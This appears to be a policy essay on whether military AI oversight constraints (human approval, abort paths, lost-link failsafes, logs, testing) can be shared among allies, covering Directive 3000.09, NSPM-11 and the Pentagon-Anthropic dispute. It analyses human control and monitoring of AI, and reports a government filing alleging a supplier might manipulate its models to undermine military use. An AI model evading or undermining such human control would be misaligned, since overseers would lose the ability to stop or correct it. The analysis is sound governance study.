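# Can oversight constraints in military AI become an exportable standard of trustworthy deployment?

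## What an oversight constraint is and what exporting one would mean

An oversight constraint is a limit, built into a system or into the rules for its use, that keeps a person able to approve, restrict or stop what the system does. Armed forces place such limits on systems that can act partly without an operator, such as drones that fly themselves or software that picks out possible targets in video. Military testers test whether these limits hold, and officials record the results.

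Most of this work happens inside one state. A defence ministry writes the rule, its own testers check the equipment and its own officials read the report. Involving other states raises two questions. The first is whether one country's limits, tests and records come to be used in another. The second is whether the same practices could support commitments on advanced AI that outsiders can check. A promise to keep a person in control of a very capable system gives little reassurance to a rival who cannot tell whether the other side keeps it. Advanced AI here includes general-purpose models, such as large language models, which have many uses that the developer did not fix in advance.

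### The main kinds of constraint

There is no single official list of oversight constraints, but the lists in circulation overlap a good deal. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sorted controls into limits on the weapon itself, limits on the environment of use, and human supervision (SIPRI, 2020). The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has a more detailed list in its non-binding draft, *Rolling text* (2025). US and Russian opposition kept a November 2026 arms conference from agreeing to a treaty mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

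**Human approval of each action** is the tightest constraint in common use. The system may find, track and rank targets, but it fires only at those an operator has selected. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous. Under its definitions, an operator may select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once switched on, even if an operator can override it.

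A requirement for human approval can be weaker than it sounds. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, only doctrine and policy require a human to select targets for some weapons, because the hardware could already act alone. A new order could then remove the constraint without any change to the weapon. People can also approve an output without judging it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports from an active conflict of officers spending as little as twenty seconds approving an AI system's outputs, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic.

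**Limits on place, time and target type** work differently because a person sets them beforehand and the weapon then acts within them. The UN draft calls for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a system can undertake on its own. The ICRC (2026) wants to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest only where no civilians are present. These limits matter most where approving each shot is impractical, as with a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. The US directive requires weapons to be designed so that, if they cannot finish an engagement within their bounds, they end it or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the geographic bound was new in the 2023 edition, as the older text limited only time.

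**An abort command** lets an operator stop a system already in action, but only if the command gets through. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a system 0 if it has no abort path, 0.5 if its abort path relies on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, such as a classified command link, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment. The paper gives this override score the largest weight, 0.30, among five measures of human control. It reports finding no published study from which to derive the weights, so the 0.30 is a judgement, but the three-step grading is useful without it.

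**Safe behaviour when the radio link fails** is the constraint that remains when jamming or distance prevents operators from approving or aborting an action. The aircraft then does whatever its makers programmed beforehand, and makers have not agreed on what that should be. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) reports that manufacturers and operators used different procedures. According to *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page in the drone maker DeltaQuad's current manual, the aircraft returns by default after 60 seconds without a link, but the user can choose other actions.

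For an armed drone, the harder question is what happens to the weapon when the link fails. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if the link was degraded or lost, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. A strike confirmed just before the link dropped could therefore still go ahead. The 2023 edition omits this rule.

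**Activity logs** let someone check afterwards whether the other constraints held, but they do not stop anything as it happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a civilian version for air-traffic control, with logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident. It also lists ways such logging fails, including late entries and data that investigators cannot trace between systems.

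### Testing, assurance and recognition

Engineers use several terms for showing that a constraint works in the machine as well as on paper. *Test and evaluation* means trials and analysis that show whether a system does what it should under stated conditions. Official texts often add *verification*, a check that the builders met the specification, and *validation*, a check that the result does the job its users need. A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which testers have tried it and for which officials have cleared it. A drone that has flown only over desert in clear weather has a narrow envelope.

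*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. The US directive comes close to this idea when it calls for testing that will provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. The earlier edition used "ensure", and the newer phrase is a softer requirement, as Scharre says. But it describes more accurately what testing can deliver, because no test programme covers every condition a weapon may meet.

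*Interoperability* is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. *Mutual recognition* is one state's acceptance of another's tests or certificates without repeating them. Neither guarantees the other. For example, two navies can exchange data while each insists on retesting the other's missiles before carrying them.

### NATO and AUKUS

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states that treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Their forces buy from many national industries, and the alliance has had a standards body since 1951 to help them fight together. The standards described in NATO's *Standardization* (2022) range from ammunition sizes and rail gauges to the words troops use with each other. Allies agree to implement common standards mainly through NATO standardization agreements, or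 STANAGs. Each ally ratifies an agreement and then implements it in its own forces (NATO, 2020), and may accept it only in part or with reservations. NATO (2017) counted more than 1,200 STANAGs. Some already apply to drones. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code, has a part on the command and control link, and NATO has drafted successive editions of STANAG 4586, on standard interfaces for drone control systems. For AI, the alliance has six principles of responsible use and a review board whose toolkits allies may choose to adopt.

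AUKUS is a much smaller partnership, between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* dates it to September 2021. Pillar I will deliver conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines to Australia. Pillar II is joint work on advanced technology, and the Australian Department of Defence lists six areas: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them. Pillar II works largely through joint development and trials, unlike NATO, which works largely through common documents. In October 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence, operators in the United States remotely controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the US coast. On 30 May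 2026 the three defence ministers announced the first Pillar II "signature project", payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* lists strike among the intended uses, so the partners will have to settle who approves which actions by a vehicle that radio signals barely reach.

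### Four levels of transfer

An ally with a large arms industry might sell a partner state a reconnaissance and strike drone that needs an operator's confirmation before each strike and returns to base if the link is lost. The buyer receives the aircraft, the ground station and the spare parts. Whether it also receives the two constraints depends on the *level of transfer*, meaning how much of the practice behind them reaches the buyer. That practice can transfer as shared wording, shared procedure, shared evidence, or checking by outsiders.

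Shared wording is the easiest to prove, because anyone can compare two official texts. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (the human judgement standard). The UK's main policy document on military AI uses "appropriate human oversight", and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which readers usually take to require closer human involvement in each use of force. British doctrine uses that phrase too. The word "appropriate" leaves each ministry to decide how much is enough. In the drone sale, shared wording means that the buyer's doctrine contains a sentence much like the seller's about human approval of strikes. An inspector could not tell from that sentence whether crews leave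 the confirmation step switched on.

With shared procedure, the buyer follows the same steps as the seller. Its operators take the same course and follow the same checklist before confirming a strike. Its technicians keep the lost-link setting on "return" and test the drone again after a software update. Proof would be an order or manual in force, along with training and maintenance records showing that units follow it. A ratified STANAG is good evidence of intent but not proof of practice, because an ally can ratify with reservations and must still implement the standard in its own forces. Counting ratifications can therefore make a practice look more widespread than it is.

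Shared evidence means that test results cross the border. The buyer of the drone would receive trial reports showing how many times testers cut the link, in what weather and under what jamming, how often the aircraft came home, and whether it ever released a weapon without confirmation. The buyer must also use the reports. Evidence of this would be a decision based on them, such as clearing the drone for service without repeating the seller's trials, which would be mutual recognition. Sellers have good reason to withhold reports, since one showing how much jamming breaks the link would help an enemy. Even the UN draft, which encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews of weapons, makes the exchange voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The reports may also not fit the buyer's needs, for example if the seller tested over desert and the buyer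 means to fly over mountains.

Checking by outsiders is the most demanding level of proof, because someone other than the buyer must be able to tell, after delivery, whether the constraints are still in place. The buyer's promise would then be a *verifiable commitment*, one whose breach another party could detect with a stated likelihood. Suppose the buyer's crews bypass the confirmation step on 5% of strike missions, and each bypass leaves a trace in the log. An inspector who reads the logs of 50 randomly chosen strike missions has about a 92% chance of finding at least one bypass (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With 10 logs, the chance falls to about 40%. Both figures assume that the logs are complete and unaltered. Proof at this level would therefore consist of an agreed right of access and trials in which inspectors try to catch planted breaches.

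An ordinary arms sale provides for very little of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over autonomous weapons once they left the country. The US directive sends foreign sales through existing technology-security and disclosure processes, and it sets no terms for how a buyer must keep a person in control. Good record-keeping by the buyer does not amount to outside checking either. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* gives its top audit grade to a force whose logs can be reviewed by a body outside the deploying unit, but that body could belong to the same ministry. The seller of the drone would need a contractual right to see the logs and a way to tell whether the buyer had handed over all of them.

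## Who sets the limits on US military AI: directives and supplier contracts

A foreign buyer of an American weapon can receive only the limits set in the United States, and those limits can change after the sale. For partly autonomous weapons, the limits come mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. For general-purpose AI models, they also come from the usage terms that AI companies attach to their products. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the directive and set out to remove the companies' terms from military contracts.

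### What the directive covers

The US Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a revised edition in January 2023. It binds only parts of the department, such as the armed services and the combatant commands that run operations. It applies from a weapon's design through testing to use in combat. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or systems that are not weapons.

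A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator selects its targets. The department's category of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The typical case is a ship's defensive gun that fires by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it.

A weapon's classification also depends on how crews intend to use it. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship in open water would meet this condition, but the same missile fired into a busy strait might not.

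### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

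Much work can happen without either approval. For major programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in US procurement, and for smaller ones it starts after a preliminary design review. Early prototypes therefore need no senior approval. Fielding is defined as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

Some weapons are exempt from the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they fire only at equipment, not people, and defend either uncrewed vehicles or crewed bases, ships or vehicles under sudden or massed attack. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. A drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without an operator choosing the targets would need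 both approvals.

An exempt weapon must still be tested. Officials must record why the exemption applies, and commanders must get approval before using the weapon outside its exempt role.

The reviewers' questions change between the two gates, from plans at the start to demonstrations at the end.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
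| Bounds on engagements | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator; the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item, though the general testing rules still apply |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
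| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

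Neither the table nor the rules behind it contain any numbers. The department defines minimising failure as cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The officials who judge each weapon decide what is acceptable, so two teams could apply the directive faithfully and accept very different failure rates.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the approved version. That wording is better suited to a missile that gets a new seeker every ten years than to software that changes every month.

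In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A legislative provision in an Emerging Technology Observatory database would require the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving its rationale and expected duration. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the general duty to build weapons that allow human judgement stays in force, at least on paper.

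No foreign official takes part in the review process. The working group that advises the reviewers must consist entirely of US government employees or serving military personnel. The directive does not require the department to publish its decisions, so an ally that wants to know whether a weapon passed has to ask.

### What the human judgement standard leaves open

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase, although its glossary defines *operator*, *failure* and *unintended engagement*. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of targets one person may oversee, and it does not list what that person must know.

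The directive also does not require a person to approve each strike. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which needs no operator once someone has switched it on. The official is right only if deciding to launch the weapon counts as being "in the loop". On that reading, a commander who releases a swarm over a defined area for an hour has exercised judgement over every strike that follows.

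Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and only lays out requirements.

### The 2023 revision and the 2026 rewrite

Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and outside experts mostly agreed. The new edition added the working group and a flowchart showing which weapons need review. It also tied AI in weapons to the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. According to Breaking Defense, these changes turned a vague review into a procedure that programme managers could follow, without adding major limits on weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association read the clearer process as permission for commanders and project managers to go ahead.

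The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. A future editor could remove the reference to a person by changing that one glossary entry.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews afterwards. No new edition appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the department has finished the update or what it changed. Part of any change may remain secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable.

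The order reopened an argument about how to define autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should now count as a weapon system, as well as the drone that hits the target. Tan agrees that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", but prefers updating the existing definitions to overhauling them.

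The broader definition that CSIS proposes would matter most for tools that help people choose targets. On its own, such a tool can fall outside the directive because it does not count as a weapon. If the department classified it as a weapon, the rules on testing, controls and training would apply. Unless the department also changed the exemptions, the tool would often still be exempt from senior review, because a tool that leaves the choice of target to an operator would be semi-autonomous.

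Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid rewrite could pose to US troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would offset any cut in testing or in commanders' ability to exercise judgement. One of the questions his office published was whether adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit an accident with an autonomous weapon so that the United States would lose its basing and overflight rights. This risk gives Washington a practical reason to care what allies think of its safeguards, because a host government that loses confidence in American drones can close its airspace to them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also said that Congress should put human decisions on force into law.

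The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into statute, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that systems allow supervision and termination, include fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would set up a repository of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

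The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that would check whether the weapons work, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version of the 2027 defense authorization bill is thinner than the Senate's and defers more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text had cleared only the committee.

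An ally can rely less on a directive than on a statute because a directive is easier to undo. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive and another can replace it, whereas Congress would have to vote to repeal a law.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

While the rewrite was pending, the Pentagon began to reorganise the people who would apply it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Hegseth memo had created a single manager for uncrewed systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described as a way to combine the military's drone operations. According to a 30 November memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the department plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January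 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The command is meant to have "service-like authorities", which in practice means the power to develop and buy equipment as well as use it. Directive 3000.09 mostly separates those jobs. The armed services design and test weapons, and combatant commanders must use them in line with their testing and approval. There is a precedent for combining the jobs, since Special Operations Command already does both. But a headquarters with a mission to build uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply would also have to notice when a system was being used outside its approval. The mission statement in the November memo covers speed, scale and cost, but not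 testing or human judgement.

### "Any lawful use": the January 2026 strategy

The directive was written for weapons, and a commercial language model is not a weapon. When the Pentagon has bought access to such models, some of the limits on their use have come from the developers' usage policies, which may forbid certain applications. Hegseth targeted those policies in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026.

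The Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. It wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and makes that speed a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department's Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

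A short January passage redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The older definition, which the 2023 directive repeats, has five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The January passage drops these terms and tells the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

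The memo gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity, as a primary criterion for buying models. The department's buyers had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Chief Digital and AI Office was also to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This could affect the weapons directive indirectly, because the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy. An official can therefore change what the directive requires by changing the strategy, without amending the directive itself.

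The January memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas with barriers to remove. Directive 3000.09 is not set by statute, but Hegseth did not mention it by name and it has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive part of it. The emphasis on "continuous field experimentation" raises another problem, because experiments do not count as fielding. If units keep trying out new systems on real missions, officials will have to decide when an experiment has become operational use and needs approval.

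### The dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic would not accept the new language in full. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), it kept two exclusions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons.

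Those exclusions still allowed a great deal of military work. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, according to NOTUS. Such work is not fully autonomous as long as people decide on the strikes. The same war showed the weakness of that condition, since human approval does not make a target valid when the data behind it are wrong. US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

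The dispute became public in February. In response, Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, as MeriTalk recounts, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and required defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. The government argued in a court filing, described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, that the company could not be trusted and might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems.

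Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where a 2018 law on supply-chain security lets an excluded company file directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It also filed a complaint in federal court in San Francisco, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views.

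In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban in a 43-page ruling that criticised the Pentagon. The government appealed on 2 April, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Days later a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply-chain risk label. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) described the panel as far more sympathetic to the government.

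According to a news report reposted on longform.social, the panel accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought its interests "seem primarily financial in nature". The judges did not want to manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. Their order was not a final decision on the merits, and at a later hearing they sounded doubtful that the company could block the label.

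For a time, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not the Pentagon, and contractors could use Claude in their commercial business but not their defence work.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. Fortune (2026) reported that her written order found the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the department's views on AI use. Reporters expected the government to appeal. The San Francisco ruling protected Anthropic against retaliation for its views, but at the end of August the separate designation under the supply-chain law was still in dispute before the D.C. Circuit. A ruling on retaliation also does not oblige the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits, because the department can still decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes.

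Other developers face the same clause because the January order covers every contract for AI services. A company that signs on those terms gives up its veto and relies on law and Pentagon policy to exclude the uses it fears. Of Anthropic's two exclusions, it gives up more on autonomous weapons than on surveillance of Americans. The Constitution and privacy law limit such surveillance, and a defense secretary cannot rewrite them. The main domestic rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which permits them after review and which the department can change. For these weapons, "any lawful use" comes close to meaning any use that the Pentagon's current policy allows.

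### What NSPM-11 asks of a system and its supplier

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in this dispute policy for the whole national security apparatus, including the intelligence agencies. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. More harshly, the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the new memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

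The text supports some of each reading. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines all four words:

- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". This is close to the idea of an operating envelope.
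- *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This asks for more than an envelope, since a robust system must cope when it leaves the conditions in which engineers tested it.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

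These are sensible engineering goals, and an ally could adopt the definitions immediately, but none of them requires a person to make a decision before the system uses force. A weapon that picks its own targets, reports what it hit and accepts a correction afterwards could meet the definition of controllability. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once in the memorandum, in a complaint that competitors neglect it. For the US itself, the White House relies on the chain of command, which it defines as the line of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This establishes who is accountable for a decision, but not how closely anyone must review it.

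The memorandum is more precise about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

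Hegseth's memo dealt with what a supplier may forbid in writing, while NSPM-11 also covers what a supplier can do to the software. A government could treat these separately, for example by accepting a written ban on using a model in fully autonomous weapons while insisting that the company be unable to turn the model off in a war. The administration restricted both, so suppliers can neither set limits on lawful use in writing nor enforce them.

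Much of the memorandum's detail is still to come. It set a 120-day deadline for standard test methods, some of which may be classified. Its only passage on allies directs the director of national intelligence to prioritise the study of foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States, and the secretary of state to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing those findings "as appropriate". It does not mention sharing American test results with allies or recognising theirs. The January strategy is similar in spirit and refers to using allies' access, investments and insights for shared objectives.

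### The case for each source of limits

Those who want the state alone to set the limits argue that it is more accountable. Voters choose a president, who directs a defense secretary, who commands the forces, and courts and Congress can check each of them, while nobody elects an AI company's managers. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Supporters also argue that a force that plans around a tool cannot have its maker reopen the terms in the middle of a campaign. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if it was to build them into sensitive systems.

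The word "lawful" sets a strong limit only where the law is detailed, and American law barely addresses human control of weapons. The officials accountable under the policy also write it, and compliance is still uneven. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. These problems are reasons for better rules and stronger inspection, and a statute would address them better than a company's terms of service.

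Defenders of supplier limits point out that the developer knows how its model fails. A company that considers a model too unreliable to choose targets unsupervised is making a technical judgement as well as a moral one, and the buyer would be wise to listen. A contract term also remains in force when a new secretary rewrites policy, at least until the contract ends. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic made a wider argument in court, saying the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

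One objection to limits set by supplier contracts is that they depend on one company's resolve. The company can drop a term under commercial pressure, or the Pentagon can switch to a competitor that never required it, which NSPM-11's preference for many vendors makes easy. On a classified network, the supplier may be unable to see whether the military is complying with its terms. A supplier able to enforce those terms by switching off a system would be a danger to the forces using it, even if its current managers meant well.

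The government is right about the switch, and I expect most allies to want the same protection for their own forces. Its case against written limits is weaker, because they don't change who is in command, and the government can refuse the contract and buy elsewhere. A more serious problem is that neither position gives anyone outside the United States a say in the limits, or even a clear view of them. Congress is the only body in this dispute that could set a limit that neither a company nor a defense secretary could withdraw alone.

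### What a foreign buyer can rely on

A rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would change the weapons that foreign buyers receive but not the buyers' obligations, because the directive never imposed any. The clause on foreign sales in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is almost identical in wording to the one in the 2023 edition. If the Pentagon relaxes its requirements for its own weapons, manufacturers will build the next version to the relaxed standard, and the training courses and manuals that foreign crews use will change to match.

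The buyer is best protected by the version of the system it received, the test reports that came with it, and the terms of the sale. A careful ministry would write the operator's confirmation step into the contract as a property of the software, require notice before any update that alters it, and keep the right to refuse an update until its own testers had tried it. A reference to "current US policy" would protect the buyer much less, since that policy is now due for review every year and can change each time.

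Commercial AI models inside a weapon make this harder. NSPM-11 protects American forces against a supplier that disables or alters a model. It gives foreign forces no such protection, so a foreign buyer has to negotiate its own, against the supplier and perhaps against Washington too.

The Anthropic dispute shows how quickly the AI model inside a product can change for reasons unrelated to its performance. When the Pentagon's label took effect, contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work. An ally that had bought a planning system built on Claude could have received a different model in the next release. The ally would then have tested a system that the manufacturer no longer supplied, and would have had to repeat its trials or persuade the Americans to share their results.

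## How test and evaluation produces evidence that can be shared

A foreign buyer that wants to avoid repeating the seller's trials has to decide how much the seller's test reports prove. A report records that one version of a system did a task a certain number of times under certain conditions. Its value to the buyer depends on how closely that version matches the system the buyer will fly, and how closely those conditions match the ones where the buyer will fly it.

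### From a requirement to a test record

For the reconnaissance and strike drone discussed earlier, which returns to base when it loses its radio link, testing starts with a written requirement. Testers need a result they can count, so "the drone shall return safely" is too vague. A usable requirement might be that, after losing its link, the drone lands within 50 metres of its base on at least 99% of occasions, in winds of up to 15 knots and under a stated level of jamming.

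The builder's engineers test the drone first, in the laboratory, in simulation and in the air. Government developmental testers also check it against its specification. At this stage a team can pick the weather, stop a flight, fix a fault and fly again the next day. These tests are good for finding faults but are a weak guide to performance in war, because the crew knows the system well and often knows what is about to happen.

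In operational testing, ordinary troops fly the drone on realistic missions against people playing the enemy. Each US armed service has an operational test agency, separate from the office buying the equipment, that judges whether the drone is *effective*, meaning units can accomplish their mission with it, and *suitable*, meaning they can operate and maintain it in the field. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work for selected programmes and must by law summarise it each year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

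Once the drone is in service, every real loss of link adds to the record, under conditions that nobody controls but that are those of actual use. A foreign buyer would learn a great deal from these logs, but they also show where the seller's forces flew, so a seller may guard them even more closely than its trial reports.

### What American guidance adds for AI

According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre for cybersecurity and software, the Pentagon's testing manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how. For AI, the main texts are an operational-test manual from December 2024 and a developmental-test guidebook from February 2025. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers developmental testing of autonomous systems.

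The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can change the output, engineers often cannot see why, and developers alter the system quickly. As a result, testers struggle to generalise from particular tests to the judgements that officials need. The department has this difficulty with its own tests of its own systems, and a foreign buyer has to generalise further.

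The guidebook's remedies include bringing testers in early, using mathematical proof where possible, and checking that the tests a requirement implies are feasible. It also distinguishes between AI that learns from examples and AI that follows rules a programmer wrote, and treats the second kind as ordinary software. The drone may contain both. Its target recogniser probably learned from images, while its return-to-base routine may be a few hundred lines of hand-written code, which is much easier to test.

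The Department of Defense sets out its operational-test rules in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), much of which concerns keeping some test data from developers. Developers train a model on one set of data and tune it on another. They share a third set with testers so that both sides can measure the model in the same way. Testers keep a fourth, *independent* set to themselves. It has no examples in common with the others and includes unfamiliar cases, so a model cannot score well by having seen the answers.

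A buyer should ask for the model's score on the independent test set. The test data are harder to share than the score, because a withheld set loses its value once it reaches the developer. A seller that gives the set to several allies, each with its own contractors, may soon need a new one. The buyer could instead build its own set, or send its images to the seller's testers to run the model on.

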